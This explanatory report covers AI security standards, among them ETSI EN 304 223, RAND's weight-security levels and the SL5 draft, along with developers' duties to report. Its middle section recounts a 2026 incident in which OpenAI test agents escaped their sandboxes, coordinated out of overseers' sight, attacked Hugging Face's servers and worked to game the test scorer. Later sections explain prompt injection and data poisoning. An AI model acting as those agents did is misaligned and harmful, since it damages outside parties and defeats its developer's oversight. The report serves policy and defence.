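# International security standards for AI software and mandatory information sharing by developers

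## What a security standard is, and why governments want information from AI developers

A security standard is a written set of requirements, agreed by a recognised body, for protecting a system against attack, theft and misuse. Banks and telephone networks have followed such standards for decades. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Standards bodies, governments and researchers are now drafting similar requirements for AI, especially for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In this report, "developer" means one of the few companies that train these models, not the many firms that build products on them or simply use them.

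Several governments also require developers to report what their models can do, how they tested them, and what has gone wrong. Authorities cannot tell whether a developer meets a security standard without information from inside the company, and they would find that information hard to judge if there were no agreed standard.

### Security and safety

Security means protecting an AI system from attackers. The most valuable thing to protect is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. Safety means protecting people from harm the system could cause, for instance by helping a user make a pathogen. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS of nine bills, laws, codes and pledges, makes a similar distinction. It defines safety as the management of risks that stem from powerful models, and security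 as the cyber and physical defences against malicious use.

Most current texts call for both security measures and information from developers. All nine texts in the CSIS comparison call for a safety framework, meaning a document where the developer states which severe risks it tests for, at what point it acts, and what it then does. Eight of the nine also call for security measures. The exception is a proposal by the American developer Anthropic.

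There is a good technical reason for mixing safety and security. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons and put filters around it, but a thief who has the weights can run the model without the filters and train the refusals away. The safeguards therefore depend on keeping the weights secure. Security also depends on safety, since a model that is good at breaking into computers is a safety problem for its developer and a security problem for everyone else.

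Politics has also made the terms less clear. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CSIS sees these changes as part of a retreat from safety language, but finds that the duties in US state bills changed little. A text's title is therefore a poor guide to its contents, and it is more useful to ask who has to protect whom, and from what.

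### From technical standard to treaty

Requirements for AI vary widely in legal force, and technical standards have the least. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO and IEC) publish joint international standards. Committees of experts, many from industry, write the drafts, and national standards bodies vote on them. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has companies, public bodies and universities as direct members, and the European Union recognises it as one of its three official standards organisations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Commerce Department, which also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). None of these bodies can fine a company for ignoring a standard, which gains legal force only when a law or contract refers to it.

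A company pledge ranks one step higher, because a named firm has promised something in public. Twenty companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which date from a summit in May 2024. CSIS thinks the light wording probably reflects bargaining with the firms in the weeks before. A firm that breaks a pledge damages its reputation but faces little other penalty. By July 2026, according to an index by the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points. The institute is a nonprofit that grades developers, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites its index.

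A contract term is more binding. The buyer, lender or funder writes it, a court can enforce it, and a developer that breaks it may lose the money. When the state is paying, it can set a funding condition, which is a rule that grants, contracts or publicly owned computing power go only to those who meet a stated requirement. National law, which a legislature writes, applies more widely because it covers every developer within its scope, even those that want nothing from the state. Treaties are the highest level. States negotiate them, and they bind only the states that join, most of which would then need to pass their own laws to bind companies.

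Laws usually take their technical detail from existing standards, since few legislators can specify how to guard a data centre. But a law can also do without a standard. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Under such a law, a developer may be able to comply by accurately describing modest precautions. The hope is that publicity will push developers to take some of the precautions that a standard would otherwise require.

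Most AI risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are beginning to turn parts of it into law, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report, a review of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries, found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

### What developers know, and what a state can ask for

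A developer sees a model's abilities grow during training, often months before release. Its staff also see the failed tests and use the model before anyone outside the company can. A government sees the released product with its safeguards on, plus whatever the developer chooses to publish. If the developer never releases the model, the government may not see any of this information.

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. They also note that no established mechanism exists for checking, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned after vetoing an earlier, stricter bill, adopted the principle "trust but verify". A state needs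 information to verify what developers say, and it can ask for five kinds.

Documents are the easiest kind of information to demand. They include the safety framework and the "system card", a report on how a developer trained and tested a particular model. The developer writes them and usually redacts the public version. A state can ask for more in confidence. For example, Cal OES, California's emergency office, receives periodic summaries of developers' own assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, about which outsiders would otherwise have almost no information.

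Test results are more specific. They come from pre-release evaluation, the testing of a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before the developer makes it available. Results can mislead even when the developer reports them honestly. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous capability may go unnoticed.

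Access to the model lets a state or an outside auditor run its own tests instead of reading the developer's results. CAISI has voluntary access agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Access demands the most from both sides, because the testers need skill and computing power and the developer has to let outsiders near its most valuable asset.

Incident reports cover what happened after precautions failed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) sets out what a report under the European Union's code of practice must contain, including the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and a root cause analysis. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. This process depends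 on the developer noticing the incident. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI's agents (models that use software tools and act over many steps with little human direction) spent two months in 2026 passing messages through a dormant German wiki, and outside researchers discovered the activity.

Employees' warnings are the only kind of information that need not pass through the company's management. A state cannot order a warning in advance, but it can forbid retaliation and give employees a channel for reporting. CSIS finds such protections in most of the nine texts, though not in New York's law or the Seoul commitments.

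### Training compute as a threshold

A law that puts duties on frontier developers must define which models it covers. Most use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP here means total operations, not operations per second.

Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb. For a model that uses all its weights on every piece of text, training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁶, operations (FLOP). California's legislature chose that threshold, together with a training cost of more than $100 million, in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Other American bills use similar thresholds,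 some with a cost or revenue test. The European Union set a lower threshold and can also designate models below it individually.

The measure is practical because a developer can calculate it from its plans before training starts, and an inspector can check it roughly against the number of chips and the hours they ran. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before the model exists, and people disagree about the tests even afterwards.

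But compute is only a loose proxy for capability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports the criticism of SB 1047 that a fixed threshold would eventually catch routine work while missing smaller models that reach worrying abilities through more efficient training. In the example above, a model with a tenth of the weights, trained on the same text, would fall far below the threshold however good its design. Bengio and colleagues add that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. A count of training operations leaves out that computing power, as well as how the developer uses the model and which safeguards are on. Such a threshold can serve as a first filter for deciding whom to question, but it is a weak measure of danger, as the events of July 2026 illustrate.

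### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a flaw and must exploit the flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that keep its released models from hacking so that it could measure their full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments without direct internet access, and meant to keep the agents apart from one another.

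Some of the tasks appear to have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for each other, and then a way onto the internet. The evaluation nonprofit METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. Some agents declined to take part and called the attack unethical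 in their logged reasoning.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. This was a loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions and cannot readily be stopped. For Hugging Face, it was an ordinary security breach except that the intruders were AI agents.

OpenAI staff saw the first signs of it. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using an earlier message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service, and the security team repaired it and closed some of the openings. The leaders of that response did not grasp that agents were communicating, or what it meant. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed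 on 7 July.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own, contained it and reported it to the police. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but could not name the model behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later another alert went off at OpenAI, this time because agents had broken into the company's own research systems. While investigating on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found an OpenAI address in its own evidence. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. A week later it added to its announcement that agents had also used four accounts on four other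 services (OpenAI, 2026).

Legislators learned of the break-in largely from public sources. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. But when the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI on 31 July to ask for a briefing, they cited the company's own posts and press reports (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). At a California hearing on 10 August, a state official said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a compulsory report, according to Mission Local. It was also doubtful whether EU law required one, since the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, as Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*.

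Compute thresholds would have been little help in identifying the most concerning model. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and described as comparable in scale to another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol also took part, but Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts its share at roughly 5% of the activity. That share depends partly on how many agents ran on each model, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, OpenAI's own explanation is based on how the prototype had behaved in training and on safeguards that were off during the test, and a count of operations measures neither.

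Outside access changed the account of what happened. OpenAI's July announcement described models going to extreme lengths to obtain the test's solutions. METR's team read the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI tools that it said were often unreliable, and reached a different view of the main motive. Within hours, the agents had worked out a general way to produce the answers. Most of their later effort, including the attack, went into learning how the automatic scorer worked, because the agents assumed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this. Better protection of the answers would therefore not have removed the main motive METR identified.

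METR had this access on OpenAI's terms. The company set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information. The agreement did not cover how well the safeguards had worked or how well OpenAI had investigated. It also excluded OpenAI's internal response, so the account of who in the company knew what, and when, comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. Its investigators stood by their conclusions, but wrote that they were conscious they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls in the drafting. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about that.

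It was not an isolated case. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing. METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The number of incidents is disputed. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed 27 to the public. OpenAI said in September that the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to PYMNTS, citing Reuters.

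## ETSI EN 304 223: baseline security requirements for all AI systems

Since December 2025, the industry has had an agreed standard for securing AI systems, though it may lack one for disclosing how AI agents misbehave. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), usually known by its number, EN 304 223, is 16 pages long and free to download. It applies to everything from a shop's chatbot to a frontier model. ETSI's *A world first* (2026), an article in the institute's magazine, calls it the first global standard to set minimum security requirements for an AI system's whole life.

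### Scope, roles and wording

The standard has no compute threshold and no exemption for small firms. It covers AI models and systems, including deep neural networks, the technology behind generative AI. ETSI did not design it for academics who build and test systems only for research and will not deploy them. It is unclear, for example, whether this exclusion applies to the OpenAI research prototype in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's staff are not academics, but ETSI does not explain whether the exclusion depends on who builds a system or on what it is for.

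ETSI divides the people and organisations involved into five groups. Developers include any business or individual that creates or adapts an AI model or system, so they are a much larger group than the few companies that train frontier models. System Operators deploy a system in their own infrastructure or maintain it. Data Custodians control data permissions and data integrity. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. Affected Entities are people and technologies affected by the system, although the printed definition covers those "not directly affected", presumably a slip for "indirectly". One organisation can hold several roles at once.

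The standard requires a Developer that finds a threat it cannot fix to tell the System Operators, who must then tell the End-users. It does not require anyone to tell a government.

Under ETSI's drafting rules, provisions worded with "shall" are requirements and those worded with "should" are recommendations. Drafters may not use "must". Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* counted 13 principles and 72 items in the version that preceded the European Standard. The current text also has 72 items, of which 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only "should".

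Some important provisions are recommendations ("should") rather than requirements ("shall"). System Operators must log what the system and its users do, but analysing the logs is only recommended, so a company could meet every requirement without anyone reading them. Operators must also test a system before deploying it, but using independent testers is only recommended.

### Threats that ordinary software lacks

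AI systems are open to new kinds of attack. A security team can read the code that ordinary software follows, but a model's behaviour comes from its training data, which attackers can try to alter. A language model also takes its instructions in the same form as the material it works on, so attackers can hide instructions in that material.

Data poisoning means planting malicious material in the data a model learns from. Suppose a bank trains a fraud detector on past payments. A gang makes hundreds of small, legitimate transfers with the same odd reference code, and the model learns to associate the code with safe payments. The gang then uses the code on a large fraudulent transfer. ETSI warns that Developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to record where they got public training data, and recommends noting the web address and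 date, so that they can later check whether their data included a page known to be poisoned.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the system will read later. For example, a job applicant could write "rank this candidate first" in white text on a white page of a CV. The recruiter wouldn't see it, but the model would receive it along with the recruiter's instructions and couldn't reliably distinguish between them. ETSI mentions this threat in the standard's introduction but doesn't define it or discuss it again.

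Model inversion uses a model's answers to recover information about its training data. An attacker with access to a face-recognition system can submit a blurred image, alter it slightly many times, and keep each change that raises the system's confidence score for a particular employee. The result may be a recognisable portrait of someone whose photograph the attacker never had. A related attack, membership inference, reveals only whether a person's record was in the training data, but this can still harm the person if the data came from an HIV clinic, for example.

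### A company chatbot, phase by phase

The standard groups its principles into five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Suppose a furniture retailer builds a chatbot that reads customers' e-mails, looks things up in internal documents and drafts replies for staff to approve. The chatbot uses another company's language model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. Under the standard, the retailer is a Developer because it created the system, and a System Operator because it runs it. The model company is also a Developer. Whoever controls the retailer's document archive is a Data Custodian.

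ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) uses a similar chatbot as one of its worked examples. It suggests measures for each provision but does not cover how to verify conformity, so the evidence described here is what a reasonable auditor might ask for.

**Design (principles 1 to 4).** Before building anything, the retailer has to write down what the chatbot is for, what the security risks are and how to deal with them. It also has to train staff according to their roles. For a chatbot, the guide suggests that this training cover, among other things, a list of the ten main risks of language-model applications from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security.

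The provision that helps most against prompt injection requires the retailer to grant the chatbot only the permissions its function requires. To draft a reply, the chatbot needs to read the incoming message and that customer's orders, but not to send mail, open the payroll folder or see other customers' orders. If an e-mail contains a hidden instruction to attach the latest supplier contracts, the model may try to follow it, but it does not have access to the contracts.

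An auditor could ask for a risk assessment dated before the build, a list of the chatbot's permissions, and a threat model (an analysis of who might attack the system and how) that includes hostile e-mails. The standard mostly recommends human oversight, but this retailer relies on staff approval to control a risk, so it has to design, verify and maintain the technical measures that support that approval.

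**Development (principles 5 to 9).** The retailer needs an inventory of the chatbot's parts and connections, version control, and separate environments for development. It has to check and clean the data and inputs, publish a policy for outsiders reporting flaws, and write and test incident and recovery plans. It also has to rerun evaluations on the model it intends to use instead of simply accepting the supplier's results.

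Good evidence would include an inventory that matches what is running and a report on the last recovery exercise. The most informative document would be a test report listing the attack e-mails that testers tried and how many worked. ETSI sets no pass mark, so the retailer would decide for itself how many successful attacks are too many.

**Deployment (principle 10).** The retailer must tell customers and staff, in accessible language, where it stores their data and how it uses them, including whether employees read the messages or the model company trains on them. It must also give them guidance on the chatbot's limits and likely failures. The notices and the user guide are the evidence, and an auditor can compare them with the contract between the retailer and the model company.

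**Maintenance (principles 11 and 12).** The model company will replace its model from time to time, and a new version may react differently to the same hostile e-mail. The retailer has to tell users before it switches. The standard only recommends repeating the security tests after a major update, which is a weakness for a system whose model can change several times a year. To check the logs, an auditor could pick one reply at random and see whether they show which e-mail and which documents the model read before drafting it. If they don't, they would be little use after an attack.

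**End of life (principle 13).** When the retailer retires the chatbot, it must involve the Data Custodian and securely delete the data and configuration details. The search index is the easiest thing to forget, and it may hold copies of passages from confidential documents. Deletion records from both the retailer and the model company would show that they had deleted the data.

### From British guidance to European Standard

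The standard began as guidance from security agencies. In November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its American counterpart, CISA, published guidelines for secure AI system development with partner agencies. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) also published the guidelines and urged managers and other decision-makers, as well as engineers, to read them.

The British government then turned the advice into a voluntary Code of Practice, with provisions that a company could check itself against. It intended from early on to extend the Code beyond Britain. Sotiropoulos wrote in the government-commissioned *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* that the Code would form the basis of a global standard at ETSI.

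ETSI published that document as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. A specification needs only the approval of ETSI's members, while a European Standard also needs the approval of the national standards bodies. Those bodies, from more than 30 countries, considered the text from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted it on the last day. The national bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

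EU countries have thus adopted as their own a text that began with the British government after Britain had left the EU. The definition of End-users still refers to "the voluntary Code", which makes sense only in the British original. According to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the British technology trade association techUK, the government will update its Code to match the European version.

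According to ETSI, the British documents had already drawn comments from hundreds of organisations and from government departments in over 20 countries, which settled much of the bargaining before the text reached a committee. ETSI calls the standard "global", but no standards body outside Europe has to adopt it. To encourage others to align with it, ETSI has published comparisons with American and Singaporean guidance.

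### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A legislature can name a standard directly in a statute, but the European Union usually uses harmonised standards instead. The law sets out general requirements, and the Commission asks a recognised standards body to work out the technical detail. The Commission then checks the result against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

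From that point the standard carries a presumption of conformity, which means authorities have to presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may use another method, but then it has to show that the method is good enough. Most firms prefer the presumption, so the voluntary standard becomes the normal way to comply.

The AI Act uses this method for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The first standard written to support the Act was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. CEN and CENELEC are the other two standards organisations the EU recognises. The Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation.

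EN 304 223 has no such status. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations. This is because the European Commission, in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), asked only CEN and CENELEC for AI Act standards and told them to take ETSI's work into account "as appropriate". ActuIA, a French news site on AI, reported that ETSI's exclusion dates back to a draft request of December 2022. The Commission included all three bodies in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), for the Cyber Resilience Act, so it has no general objection to ETSI.

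ETSI says its standard is positioned to support the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions. Its content may do so, and a company could offer compliance with EN 304 223 as evidence that it meets those provisions. But the company would have to argue that it does, because the presumption of conformity does not apply.

Procurement is a quicker route, since a buyer can put a standard into a contract without waiting for a legislature. Public bodies have started to move in this direction. NCSC-IE's *Secure AI Adoption* (2026), public-sector guidance from Ireland's cybersecurity agency, works through an example of a department building a chatbot for citizens and includes an appendix on the ETSI guidelines. It advises departments but does not yet set a condition for suppliers. The standard can also spread through private contracts, because it recommends that companies make sure their outside providers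 follow it.

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A country that writes its own AI security rules may therefore have to justify the departure to its trading partners. National security counts as a legitimate aim, which gives governments wide discretion over AI rules. It is also debatable whether EN 304 223 qualifies as an international standard, because European national bodies approved it. ISO and IEC standards qualify much more clearly.

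### The neighbouring standards

ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, instead sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, covering who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it reviews its own performance. Outside auditors can certify a company against it. A certificate is evidence of orderly management, but a well-managed company can still run a chatbot with too many permissions. *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), from Britain's national standards body, BSI, maps 42001 to the AI Act's obligations for companies that already use the standard, which suggests that 42001 alone does not cover those obligations.

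ISO/IEC 27090 is closer to ETSI's subject because it covers security threats to AI systems. It was still a draft in May 2026, when CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) adopted the ISO/IEC draft's definition of data poisoning. The CEN-CENELEC document, prEN 18282, is also a draft and is meant to support the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems.

The CEN-CENELEC draft goes into much more detail than ETSI's standard. For each of its main threats, it has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. A chapter on testing includes a clause on acceptance criteria. The draft defines indirect prompt injection and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the German catalogue entry, gives 15 July 2026 as the deadline for public comments and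 lists the draft at prices from €149.80. As of June, CEN-CENELEC planned to publish the final version on 12 January 2027.

| Standard | Subject | Status | Cited in the Official Journal for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security of any AI model or system | Adopted December 2025 | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Published 2023 | No |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Security threats to AI systems | Draft as of May 2026 | No |
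| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems | Draft, publication planned for January 2027 | Not yet |
| EN 18286 | Quality management under the AI Act | Published July 2026 | Yes, October 2026 |

None of these was written to protect a frontier model's weights from a foreign intelligence service, and the AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models.

### Is it too general, too slow and too narrow?

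An auditor would find much of EN 304 223 hard to apply. Developers have to make systems that "withstand" attacks, but ETSI does not specify which attacks or how often the system may fail. System Operators may weigh the cost of a control against their own tolerance for risk. Only one provision mentions model weights, and it requires "proportionate protections" where the weights could be confidential. A frontier developer and a small start-up could both claim to meet this requirement with very different defences.

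ETSI leaves further detail to companion documents. One of them, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to assess a system against the standard, but it was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK. ETSI has also published a specification for the computing platforms that run AI, as CADE's *ETSI publishes security standard for AI computing platforms* reports. It plans a more prescriptive report on generative AI.

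ETSI's baseline for smart household devices was also general until a companion specification gave testers a common method. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* quotes Germany's cybersecurity office as finding that the method makes test results comparable. This precedent applies only partly to AI. A tester can check in minutes whether every camera of one model ships with the same password, but there is no such yes-or-no test for resistance to prompt injection, because a chatbot that ignores a thousand hostile e-mails may follow instructions in the next one.

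Slowness is a fairer criticism of CEN and CENELEC than of ETSI, which turned its specification into a European Standard in only eight months. But the standard never mentions AI agents, and the newest dated work in its reference list is from 2024.

The AI Act standards have taken far longer. The Commission first asked for them in 2023 and later set a deadline of 31 August 2025, but the cybersecurity draft did not go out for comment until May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that drafts could skip the final vote after a successful consultation, leaving any comments for the next version. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that the emergency measures could undermine consensus.

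The late standards contributed to a change in EU law. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, records that the EU postponed the obligations for high-risk systems in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists the late standards among the reasons the burden on companies was heavier than expected.

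General wording partly protects against this problem. A duty to analyse AI-specific threats also covers attacks that nobody had thought of in 2025, while a list of named attacks and pass marks would already need revising. The two complaints therefore conflict, because a more precise text would go out of date sooner. The best compromise is probably to keep the principles stable and revise the test methods often, provided those methods are published. ETSI (2026) has also published a method for automated, continuous checks, arguing that a one-off audit is no longer enough for systems that keep changing.

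The most important gap for frontier models is that EN 304 223 does not require a Developer to find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a pathogen or break into a hospital's network. A Developer could therefore follow the standard faithfully and release a model that nobody had tested for such capabilities. ETSI puts misuse outside its guide's scope, but argues that measures such as access control, rate limits and monitoring reduce it anyway. This is reasonable for a baseline that must also suit businesses such as furniture retailers.

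The standard only partly covers the Hugging Face break-in. It requires separate, technically isolated development environments with minimal access, and an auditor who applied the same principle to OpenAI's test environment might have found the openings that the agents used. But ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate an AI model, whereas in the July 2026 break-in the models were the attackers. The standard also has no provision for testing whether a model can escape its environment.

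## Security Level 5: protecting model weights from theft by states

In its baseline, ETSI asks for "proportionate protections" where model weights may be confidential. A developer can judge what is proportionate only after deciding which thieves it wants to keep out. The American research organisation RAND (2024) built its report *Securing AI Model Weights* around that decision.

RAND focused on weights because stealing them spares the thief the cost of training. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running it cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. Weights are also easier to guard than ideas, because they take up terabytes, while an engineer can memorize a model's architecture.

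### Five levels, defined by the attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff of frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These include guessing a password, bribing an employee and, at the extreme, taking over the site by military force. RAND estimated which attackers could carry out each one, then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to the kind of attacker a system should withstand.

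| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures that first appear at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that hinders copying, two independent layers of defence |
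| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits on output, four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL4 and SL5 both concern states but differ in how much effort the state makes. SL4 covers operations that a leading state can run more than 100 times a year, and SL5 covers the few that matter most to it.

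RAND says that SL1 to SL4 systems "can likely thwart" the attacker. It makes a weaker claim for SL5, that the system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the attacker's operations. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and expected developers to need help from national security agencies.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The public record cannot settle the disagreement, because many of the national security experts told RAND that most such operations never become public.

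Attackers have also become more capable since 2024. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that AI agents can now carry out complex cyber tasks on their own. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a common test of hacking ability. A gang with such agents might carry out attacks that RAND thought only states could, so the measures listed for SL3 may no longer be enough to reach it.

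### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned RAND's top level into detailed requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that has brought together about 100 engineers and security specialists from AI developers, government and data-centre companies. OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head both contributed, although being acknowledged does not mean they endorse the document. Despite its name, it is a preliminary draft (version 0.1) and does not come from a recognised standards body.

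The imagined attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, and is targeting an AI company close to automating its own research. RAND had assumed that most frontier models must be available online to customers, which makes them hard to isolate. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to get more value from using its best models internally than from offering them to customers, so it would lose less by cutting them off from the internet.

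The standard is an overlay on NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US agencies and many of their contractors use. The catalogue leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in. An overlay selects controls, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance for a particular setting. For instance, control SC-29 requires an organisation to use diverse technologies for components that the organisation must specify. The SL5 overlay specifies the encryption devices at the edge of each site and requires at least two from different manufacturers.

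The 43 controls fall into 10 families, and 20 of them concern communications or the supply chain. A company would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, which Thiergart and colleagues plan to map in later versions.

The Task Force started with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to prepare. A chipmaker has to design security features into a chip before manufacturing begins, and a builder can shield a room against radio leakage far more easily during construction than afterwards. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so, which is enough time to rewrite much of a company's software but too short to build a data centre.

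### Enclaves, encryptors, buildings and people

An SL5 network has no connection to outside networks, though it may link several of the company's own sites. Within this network, "weight enclaves" contain the most sensitive models and every machine that needs direct access to their weights. Each enclave occupies a single site, and no network link may connect two enclaves directly. Only tested and cryptographically signed code runs inside an enclave. Researchers and AI models run their experiments elsewhere on the SL5 network, in confined environments.

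This design would have made the Hugging Face break-in much harder, because OpenAI's agents found a path from their sandboxes to the internet, and an SL5 network should have no such path. Thiergart and colleagues regard a misaligned model as a kind of insider, but this version has no measures specifically for misaligned models.

Data travelling between sites must pass through two encryption devices of different makes in turn. An attacker who knows a flaw in one, or has tampered with it at the factory, still has to defeat the other. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even this would protect a long-distance link against a state.

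The buildings meet American standards for rooms where intelligence staff handle highly classified material. Visitors enter through interlocking doors. Wireless devices are banned, as are windows wherever safety codes allow. Walls and racks have to block electromagnetic signals, because a spy can reconstruct data from a computer's faint emissions. The racks that process the most sensitive models need 100 decibels of shielding, which reduces a signal's power by a factor of ten billion.

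The AI chips must protect the weights even if an attacker controls the server containing the chips. Current chips do not meet this requirement. Memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a secure area in the server's main processor. Commercial chipmakers also do not design their chips to resist physical attack.

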